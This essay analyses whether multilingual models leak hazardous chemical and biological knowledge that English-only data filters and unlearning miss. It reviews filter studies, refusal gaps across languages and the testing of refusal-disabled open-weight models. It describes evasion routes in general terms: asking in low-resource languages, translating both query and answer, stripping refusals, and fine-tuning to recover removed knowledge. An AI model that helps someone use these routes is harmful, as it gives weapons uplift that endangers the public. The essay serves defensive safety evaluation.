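O'Brien and colleagues infer from the low WMDP scores that their filters had high recall. This is reasonable for their own training data, which contained very little non-English text. A filter that missed every hazardous Russian document would have produced nearly the same scores, because the data contained hardly any such documents.

Testing the finished models in Russian wouldn't help either, because EleutherAI says that they work only in English and can't translate or write in other languages.

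A multilingual model's training data contains far more text in languages that an English keyword list can't screen, and the model can learn from that text. It may then use the knowledge in English too, as Lu and Koehn's models did with some of the false news planted in other languages.

A multilingual model filtered only in English might also be less resistant to further training. The Deep Ignorance models were slow to relearn the biology, presumably because they had so little of it to build on. A model that had picked up part of the subject from Russian or Chinese documents would have more to build on, so fine-tuning on English papers might raise its scores much sooner. Testing this would require training at least two multilingual models from scratch, and O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing for the English models alone.

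## Filters that read many languages

An English keyword list misses most words in a Russian text, but a classifier built on a multilingual model might still recognise the subject. Developers already use such classifiers to remove abusive or low-quality text from training data, and the results are the closest available evidence on whether a hazard filter could work in many languages.

### Nine languages out of 1,811

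The best-documented example is Apertus, two open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly by Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) reports that they were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it not in English. The toxicity filter covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

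The filter passes each document through XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages, to produce an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the document's content. Similar texts tend to have similar embeddings, even in different languages. A separate small network for each language turns the embedding into a toxicity score. The training examples covered bias about race, gender, religion and ability, as well as violence and abuse. The researchers removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. They did not design the filter to catch weapons-related science.

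The nine languages include several of the largest on the web, but not Russian. FineWeb-2, Apertus's main source of non-English text, has 605 million Russian documents and 428 million German ones, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxicity detection by researchers at Meta. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied neither toxicity nor quality filtering beyond the 20 largest languages, because the amount of text falls off quickly after those.

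The researchers also exempted much of the English text from the toxicity filter because an earlier classifier had already filtered it for educational value. This text included all the English web-crawl data in the first stage of training and the last two. Selecting educational pages probably removes most abusive text, but it would tend to keep clear explanations of hazardous biology.

In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens of Apertus's training data. They searched it in eight languages for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. About 3 million English documents contained at least one term, as did about 1.5 million documents in the other seven languages combined. Most matches were for common chemicals with many ordinary uses, but rarer terms that the researchers tie unequivocally to weapons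 also appeared in substantial numbers outside English. They conclude that safety requires curating data in many languages. They did not search for the chemical terms in Russian, Chinese or Arabic.

### Removing the same share of every language

A fixed percentage works best when unwanted text is about equally common in every language, which may not be true of hazardous text. In the chemical counts, German had almost five times as many matching documents as French (580,000 compared with 120,000), although FineWeb-2 has only 1.3 times as many documents in German as in French. Differences in spelling may account for some of this gap, and a matching document isn't necessarily hazardous.

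Suppose that a share h of the documents in a language is hazardous and that the filter removes the top 5%. Even if the classifier ranks every hazardous document above every harmless one:

highest possible recall = the smaller of 1 and 0.05/h

A filter that removes a fixed 5% of documents misses at least half of the hazardous ones if 10% of the documents are hazardous. If only 0.1% are hazardous, it can catch them all, but at least 98% of what it removes is harmless. Hazardous biology probably makes up well below 5% of ordinary web text in any language, so the problem would usually be the loss of harmless text. In a collection of virology papers, the hazardous share could easily exceed 5%, and the filter would then miss some hazardous documents however good the classifier was.

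The main alternative to removing a fixed percentage of each language's documents is a fixed score threshold, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for their English filter. A threshold removes more documents where more are hazardous, but only if a given score means the same thing in every language. Otherwise, a threshold chosen in English could miss nearly all the hazardous documents in a language where the classifier gives lower scores. A percentage avoids this problem because it depends only on how documents rank within their own language. The safest option is probably a separate threshold for each language, which requires labelled hazardous and harmless examples in each.

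### Training in some languages and filtering in others

Labelled examples are scarce in most languages, so researchers have tested whether a classifier can work in languages it was not trained on. The most detailed tests are of quality filters, which pick out informative, well-written text.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French web pages. Its ranking correlated closely (0.88) with that of a classifier trained on French. They also used each classifier to select French training text for a small language model. The average benchmark score was 41.5% with the Nordic classifier, 40.9% with the French one and 39.5% with no filter. Retraining a classifier with a different random sample could change the French score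 by 0.8 points, so the first two results are effectively tied.

A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less well with the French one (0.71). Turki and colleagues suggest that the languages' closely related grammar may be the cause. But this classifier was also trained on a different set of high-quality examples, which could explain the drop equally well. Turki and colleagues also warn that all the classifiers may partly recognise formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles, rather than quality.

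In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated a random 0.1% of the text in FineWeb-2's 100 largest languages (about 5 million documents) into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers. They used the scores as labels to train a small network that works from the embedding of the original document, so it can score new documents without translating them.

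The table compares this method with two others. In each case, the researchers trained a model with one billion parameters on the selected text in a single language and tested it on regional exam questions.

| Language | Classifier trained on examples in many languages | Classifier trained on translated labels | Classifier trained only on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 35.8% | 33.6% | 35.4% |
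| Japanese | 34.5% | 36.5% | 34.5% |
| French | 39.4% | 41.5% | 37.7% |
| Portuguese | 31.4% | 32.3% | 33.4% |

No method is consistently best, and the classifier trained only on English does as well on average as the one trained on examples in many languages. This comparison doesn't include an unfiltered model, but in a separate test on English and 20 other languages, the English-only classifier did clearly better than no classifier. An English-trained classifier can therefore be useful in other languages if it works from multilingual embeddings, which the English-only classifier in the Deep Ignorance filter does not.

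However, scores shift between languages. Sabolčec and colleagues' classifier still distinguished encyclopedia-style articles from ordinary web pages in languages missing from its training data, but it gave both lower scores than in the languages it was trained on. This matters little for a quality filter that keeps the best 10% of each language, but a hazard filter with one threshold for all languages would catch less of the hazardous text in the untrained ones.

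Studies of chat safety also find partial transfer between languages. *Opir* (2026) notes that translated harmful content can get past filters designed around English. It introduces a family of safety classifiers, with multilingual versions trained on translations into 23 languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) adapted English examples into eight languages and reports that the resulting classifier also worked well in languages it was not trained on. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026), which examines filters for fine-tuning data, found that the layers most sensitive to harmful content only partly overlap across languages. Its filter combines shared layers with language-specific ones.

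### Translating each document first

Another approach is to translate every document into English and then run an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* tested this on toxic text in 17 languages. The table gives each approach's best area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first column of results is for classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test. Such classifiers exist for only some languages.

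| Language | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other data | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
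| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil, Telugu | – | 0.38 to 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.49 |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of the 16 languages where the two can be compared. Four of those wins mean little, because both approaches did worse than guessing. All five Indian languages in the study scored below 0.5, but their test texts came from the same dataset, so the cause may be the dataset rather than the languages. The comparison also uses the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, chosen after seeing the results, which favours translation because it had more combinations to choose from. With one fixed classifier, translation still won in 12 languages.

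Translation had a larger advantage in languages with more available text and better translations, so it helps least in the languages with the fewest alternatives. Translation models sometimes refused to translate harmful text, though fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B for translation reduced refusals in every language. A hazard filter could treat a refusal as a reason to set the document aside for review.

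### What each approach costs

Translating everything would take a lot of computing. Sabolčec and colleagues spent about 750 hours on H100s, a type of high-end graphics processor, to translate 0.1% of the text in 100 languages with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, translating all of it would take about 750,000 hours, over a third of the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports for training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A smaller translation model would need less computing, but in *Translate, then Detect*, GPT-4o, a large commercial model, gave the best results in nine of the eleven languages with above-chance scores.

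A first-stage filter that uses little compute would reduce the time needed for translation. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used passed only about 8% of documents to their classifier. If a multilingual first stage also passed on 8%, translating those documents would take about 60,000 hours. But the first stage would need high recall in every language, because any hazardous document it missed would never reach the translator.

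Classifying embeddings takes much less computation than translating documents, since a small encoder reads each document once and the network on top of it is tiny. Sabolčec and colleagues point out that developers can reuse the same embeddings for several tasks. A developer who already computes them for a quality filter could add a hazard classifier with little extra computation, and would mainly need to pay for labelled examples.

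### Why hazardous science may be different

None of the language-by-language results above concern hazardous science, which should in some ways be easier to recognise across languages than toxicity. *Translate, then Detect* notes that insults depend on culture, often have no equivalent in another language, and are deliberately disguised. A laboratory method means much the same in Russian as in English, and technical writing includes many international names and symbols.

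A hazard filter has to make a much finer distinction, though. An encyclopedia article differs from an advertisement in vocabulary, structure and tone, but a hazardous virology paper may differ from a harmless one in only a few paragraphs. A single embedding for the whole document could easily lose that difference. A classifier that had partly learned formatting might also flag research papers in every language and miss the same information in a forum post.

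Mistakes also matter more in hazard filters than in quality filters. A quality filter still works if it discards some good articles, but a hazard filter that misses a few detailed documents may let a model learn something hazardous. A correlation of 0.88 across all French pages is weak evidence that two classifiers agree on the most hazardous 0.1%.

Quality filtering could even increase the share of hazardous papers in the text that remains. Apertus's quality filter favours structured, knowledge-rich text, and in the last two stages of training it kept only the top 10% in the languages it covered. Scientific papers, including hazardous ones, would probably pass that filter more often than ordinary web pages.

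### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described filtering training data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons information, but with little detail about language. In Anthropic's experiments, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to score documents, then trained new models without those that scored above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the original model's advantage over guessing. They do not state which languages the training data contained, which ones the classifier could read, or whether anyone tested the filter outside English.

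The report also suggests that a classifier's score on artificial documents may not predict how well it filters real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, was the best classifier on documents that Claude had written for the test, with an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small model. But when the researchers added it as a second step in the real filter, WMDP scores rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ from the artificial ones. Translating artificial test documents into Russian would be an easy way to estimate recall in Russian, but the estimate could mislead for the same reason.

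OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for gpt-oss, according to the gpt-oss model card. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. Neither the model card nor OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) names the languages the filters cover. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training text as "mostly English", but the models work in many languages. On an academic exam professionally translated into 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% at its highest reasoning setting, ranging from 62.4% in Yoruba to 85.9% in Spanish.

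Despite this omission, the filters may work in languages other than English. Anthropic's classifier is a language model and may well read several languages. The documents date from August 2025, and both companies may have changed their filters since. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), that such companies have the resources for this kind of research but keep the details of their training secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

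### The missing experiment

No known published experiment compares a multilingual model whose training data was filtered for hazardous content only in English with one whose data was filtered in every language. Lu and Koehn's experiment with false news stories comes closest, but they added the stories by fine-tuning a model that was already trained. Nobody has shown how much hazardous knowledge a model learns from the documents that an English filter misses, or how much of that knowledge it can use in English.

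Biderman attributes the shortage of public research on filtering to its cost and the time it takes. A well-funded laboratory could afford a small filtering experiment. Sabolčec and colleagues trained all their models, with up to eight billion parameters, in about 33,000 H100-hours, less than 2% of the time used to train gpt-oss-120b. But they trained only their smallest models from scratch, and those models scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice exams. An experiment on hazardous knowledge with models that small might find no difference between filters because none of the models had learned enough biology.

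Researchers could measure a filter's recall in each language without training a language model. Apertus's training data is public, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built and searched their index with less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the models. Specialists who read Russian or Chinese could label a sample of this data and check how many of the hazardous documents a filter catches. Unlike the web pages in the Deep Ignorance test, the sample would have to include documents that contain none of the search terms.

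## What leakage means for safeguards against biological and chemical misuse

Nobody has measured how much real weapons knowledge leaks across languages, so any estimate of the danger is indirect. Leaked knowledge helps an attacker only if other safeguards don't block it and it includes something the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. A commercial chatbot may refuse a question in Hindi even if its model contains the answer, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove the refusals and ask again.

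### Industry guidance on testing in many languages

The most relevant industry guidance is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum warns that attackers don't work only in English. Tests for CBRN capabilities are mostly in English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

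The Forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the time, tools and expertise they would otherwise have. Counting refusals doesn't measure this, because a model that answers a question in Swahili might give nonsense, or facts that anyone could find by searching the web in Swahili. The Forum therefore wants researchers to establish what a web search in each language would provide. It also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure may come from the model or from the classifiers around it, and the two need different fixes.

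No developer can test every language in full, so the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get full capability tests, a second group would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would get a minimum safety check. Developers would choose languages by number of speakers, variety of language families and scripts, available resources, regional threat activity, and the likelihood that attackers would exploit weak coverage. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, since an attacker can choose a language that few ordinary users use with the model.

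A developer who has removed hazardous knowledge would also need to judge each language by how much its script and grammar differ from those of the languages used for unlearning, and by how much hazardous text the training data contains in that language. An English filter could have missed that text.

The Forum also prefers tests written in each language to translations of English ones, because translations can sound unnatural or shift in meaning. Writing such tests requires both native fluency and expertise in weapons risks, and few people have both. Every translator, translation service and annotation platform involved creates another chance for hazardous test questions to leak.

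The brief lists five ways safeguards fail: translated jailbreaks, mixed languages, altered scripts, malicious instructions hidden in foreign-language documents, and misunderstandings of what counts as harmful in another culture. It doesn't mention unlearning or the filtering of training data. The Forum's most relevant point is that much technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so English-only assessments "may understate what a model can surface". This applies directly to a filter that misses Russian documents, although the Forum doesn't make the connection.

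The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) has a separate category, "capability limitation", for methods that keep harmful biological knowledge out of a model, and describes these methods as common for language models. A developer who followed both documents would consider filtering and would test in several languages, but neither document gives advice on checking whether the filter had worked in those languages.

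### Refusals in ten languages

The Forum's main example of multilingual testing also concerns refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but had no category for biological or chemical weapons.

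Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one gave acceptable responses to only about half of the prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

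An automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The most common cause was that the judge often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. A developer who relied on the judge alone would tend to overestimate the model's safety in those languages.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative, since they used one run per language and few reviewers. Even a much larger test of this kind would not detect leakage, because a model can refuse to answer while it still retains the knowledge.

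### Hosted models

People can use a hosted model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls, so the operator can place several safeguards between leaked knowledge and a user. The model may refuse. An input classifier may block the question, and an output classifier may block the answer. For a language L, the share of hazardous questions that get a useful answer is roughly:

useful answers(L) = k(L) · r(L) · c(L)

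Here k(L) is the share of questions the model could answer in language L, r(L) is the share it doesn't refuse, and c(L) is the share the classifiers let through. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusals and classifiers each fail on 10% of English questions, while refusals fail on 25% of Hindi questions and classifiers on 20%. Then 1% of the English questions and 5% of the Hindi questions get past both.

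This calculation optimistically assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the model's refusal training works poorly in a language, a classifier built on similar data may work poorly in it too. If both failed on the same Hindi questions, as many as 20% would get through. Leakage in a hosted model is therefore most dangerous in languages where the other safeguards are also weak.

Developers can repair such gaps after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists updating the safety filters, monitoring use, revoking access and shutting the system down as options. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a project by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tracks how AI systems handle biological requests. Its scores change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies modify their safeguards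 over time.

Multilingual classifiers are also available. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces two small open models trained in 46 languages to recognise harmful prompts. The training data includes harmful and harmless examples in every language, so that the models don't flag a prompt just because its language is unfamiliar. The company that developed the models tested them on general harms, not specifically on weapons. They also screen only the user's prompt, so they would miss a hazardous answer to a question that looked harmless.

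Developers can offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that they report whether safeguards are adequate for each major form of access, rather than only once per model. Leakage could matter little in a public chatbot with strong classifiers but much more in a version with relaxed restrictions for researchers.

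### Open-weight models

Anyone with a model's parameters can run it without classifiers and train it not to refuse. In the formula, r(L) and c(L) both rise towards 1, which leaves only k(L), the knowledge itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones. The argument that an open-weight model is safe therefore has to depend much more on the absence of hazardous knowledge.

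A developer can't recall an open-weight model after finding that hazardous knowledge was not fully removed in some language. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that an update works only if users choose to install it. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of hosted ones. By the same reasoning, open-weight developers have to test removal in multiple languages before release.

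*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological capabilities in AI agents, includes dataset excision and unlearning among its suggested safeguards. It also mentions a proposal to leave the most dangerous capabilities out of widely available models while giving accredited researchers access to those capabilities. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that no existing method gives reliable assurance for open-weight models.

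*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites O'Brien and colleagues in support of data filtering. They found that filtering made their model more than ten times as resistant to relearning hazardous biology as safeguards added after training did. But their model worked only in English, and a multilingual model might be less resistant.

### The weapons tests for Apertus 1.5

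Developers can assess an open-weight model without relying on its refusals. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second generation of the Swiss Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, was tested this way before release. The researchers reasoned that anyone can train refusals away, so they assessed what the models could do without them. They tested the normal versions alongside "abliterated" copies, in which they had disabled the internal mechanism behind refusals.

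The testers assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker who asks the model how to build a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon at home. They excluded biological weapons because making and maintaining them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are very hard to obtain and assemble. They considered tests for these two kinds of weapon important for frontier models but not a primary concern for a medium-sized model like Apertus.

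The tests covered English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic. Serbian was included as a low-resource language with a different alphabet and a notable number of users in Switzerland. The models refused less often in Serbian. In two other tests, the models in every language except Serbian warned users about harmful health advice and rejected questions about a lawsuit that never happened.

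Xu and colleagues still judged the models safe to release. The abliterated copies, which had their refusals removed, wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none of those examined contained enough information to build a weapon at home or added anything to what was already on the web. If a model gives no useful help even without refusals, a lower refusal rate in Serbian doesn't make it dangerous.

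That argument is sound, but it covers only the attacks the testers considered. They don't publish the test cases, because the criteria could help someone with bad intentions, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough the tests were in each language. They gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against biological and chemical weapons, but report no separate findings from it. They also don't describe testing copies of the model fine-tuned on weapons-related text, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats malicious fine-tuning as essential to any worst-case assessment.

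The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.2 on an automatic test of translation from English into Serbian in Cyrillic, compared with 54.9 for its predecessor. It scored 58.0 for Croatian, which is very similar to Serbian but uses the Latin alphabet, so it may have written Serbian in Latin letters, which human testers could still read. If it had instead been unable to write coherent Serbian, a useless recipe in that language would have revealed little about what it knew.

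The lower refusal rate in Serbian isn't cross-lingual leakage, because nobody had tried to remove the knowledge. When Xu and colleagues summarise their data preparation, they mention removing personal information and toxic text, but not weapons knowledge. They describe the model's limited capability as the main defence against malicious use, and a more capable successor would have less of this protection. But their procedure of disabling refusals and then testing in several languages would work well for testing a model whose hazardous knowledge had been removed.

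### Asking in English instead

Leakage in other languages matters less if an attacker can get the same answers by asking in English, and whether they can depends on the safeguard. The table continues the invented example, in which 1% of English questions and 5% of Hindi questions get past a hosted model's refusals and classifiers. Each figure is the share of questions that get a useful answer, assuming the model can answer 80% of hazardous questions in English and 60% in Hindi before removal, and 10% in English and 40% in Hindi after a removal that worked mainly in English.

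| Model | Hosted, English | Hosted, Hindi | Open-weight, English | Open-weight, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.8% | 3% | 80% | 60% |
| Removed mainly in English | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 40% |

If no hazardous knowledge has been removed from an open-weight model, a lower refusal rate in Hindi is irrelevant, because an attacker who has disabled the refusals will get the best answers in English.

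The objection also partly applies to hosted models, because their refusals are not always stronger in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from five companies, in 61 configurations with various settings, on 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, repeating every prompt ten times. Refusals failed most often in English in 22 of the configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, so the pattern seems to depend on the developer. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese.

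Averages may understate the problem for weapons. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt was to refuse in each language than its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty would predict. The prompts with the largest unexplained gaps were often about physical harm, including weapons. Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, so an attacker who repeated a question might eventually get an answer.

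If the English knowledge is gone, an attacker can't recover it by asking in English, and a language in which the knowledge survived may be the easiest alternative. In the example, switching from English to Hindi after the removal quadruples the share of useful answers from the open-weight model, but the size of that gap is invented. In the translated WMDP tests, Hindi questions recovered almost nothing after RMU, though clearly more after a cruder method.

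The attacker wouldn't need to speak Hindi, since a separate translation model could translate both the question and the answer. It might have to translate both, because Skow and colleagues found that unlearning usually carried over well when only the question was in another language. Each translation could garble a quantity or a technical term, which matters more for a laboratory procedure than for a multiple-choice question.

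If unlearning has only hidden hazardous knowledge, someone with enough computing power and skill may be able to recover it in English by fine-tuning an open-weight model, as Doshi and Stickland did. Such a person has little need to query the model in another language, such as Hindi. Translation matters more for people without those resources and for users of hosted models, who usually can't change the parameters.

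If a filter misses a Russian document, an English question may draw out some of what the model learned from it. An English test would then detect part of the leak, but it would probably miss knowledge that doesn't transfer from its original language, like most of the claims that Lu and Koehn planted in Hausa.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

Even a large leak on a benchmark may add little to the real danger. WMDP tests knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one. The larger Apertus 1.5 model answered 56.7% of its questions correctly, about as many as Llama 3.3 70B, yet its abliterated copy produced no recipe that the testers considered usable. (The comparison is loose, because WMDP covers biology and cybersecurity as well as chemistry, and the testers excluded biological weapons.)

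Developers who assess weapons risk use more than multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines WMDP and a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures with independent studies of uplift. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment of that model relied mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. None of the leakage experiments has measured what a person could do with the leaked answers.

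Making a weapon also takes practical skill that a text can't fully convey. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial designed to measure this skill, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The tasks required manual dexterity, sterile technique, specialised equipment and procedures lasting several days. Translated multiple-choice questions don't measure the ability to do this work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studies novices doing written and coding tasks, which are closer to what leaked text could help with.

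Models also perform worse in many of the languages where removal might fail. Vij and colleagues saw more invented facts and gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in languages with more training text. A confident but wrong answer could delay an attacker. These errors offer less protection in Russian, which models handle well and where Skow and colleagues most often found the largest leak after RMU.

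Finally, an attacker may not need the leak. A Russian document that reached the training data from the public web may still be online, and even a perfectly filtered model could help interpret it if someone pasted it into the prompt. Another open-weight model may have the same knowledge in English. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in August 2025, several leading open-weight models did about as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a test of practical biological knowledge. As long as comparable models without any removal are free to download, closing a language gap in one model adds little protection. Their availability also weakens the case for removing the knowledge in any language.

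### Why the effect could grow

Some of these reassurances are weakening as models improve. In the same OpenAI test, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time. More capable models can more easily turn scattered facts into practical help, so the same amount of leaked knowledge becomes more useful.

A model's poor ability in a language is also only a temporary protection, because further training can improve it. Xu and colleagues gave the smaller Apertus 1.5 model extra training in varieties of Romansh, a language with few speakers. Human ratings of its translations from German into one variety, Sursilvan, rose from 51.8% for the previous version to 77.1%. Tse and colleagues list easy adaptation to low-resource languages among the main benefits of open-weight models. The same adaptation could let a model express hazardous knowledge in a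 language in which it previously couldn't. If a test found no hazardous knowledge in Telugu before such training, its result would no longer be reliable afterwards.

Nobody has tested this directly. The new training might instead strengthen the connection between Telugu and English, so that earlier unlearning in English carries over better. Until someone tests it, developers should treat a low score in a language the model handles poorly as applying only to that version of the model.

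### What English-only testing can support

English tests can support narrow claims about removal, and the wording should match what the developer measured.

| Test in English | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP before and after unlearning | The model answers fewer of these questions in English | The knowledge is gone, or other languages can't recover it |
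| A filter's recall on labelled documents | The filter catches this share of similar English documents | The training data contains little hazardous text in any language |
| Accuracy of a model trained on filtered data | The model shows little of the tested knowledge in English | The model learned nothing hazardous from other languages |
| Refusals and classifiers in one product | The product blocked this share of the English prompts | The safeguards work in other languages or other products |

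For a model that works only in English, such as the Deep Ignorance models, testing in English covers nearly everything a user could ask.

To claim that removal works across languages, a developer needs scores in each language from before and after the removal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, script, type of harm and method of questioning, instead of as a single average. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests under which developers would also explain how the results influenced their decisions. A developer who tested only in English might write, "After unlearning, accuracy on these biology questions fell to near chance in English. We did not test other languages."

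A developer can publish that much without revealing hazardous test questions. Xu and colleagues already disclose part of it for Apertus 1.5. They name the five languages they used in their weapons tests, acknowledge the lower refusal rate in Serbian, and state that they did not evaluate the models' quality in the many languages with little training text. But they ran WMDP in only one language, so its scores don't measure how much hazardous knowledge the models can express in other languages.
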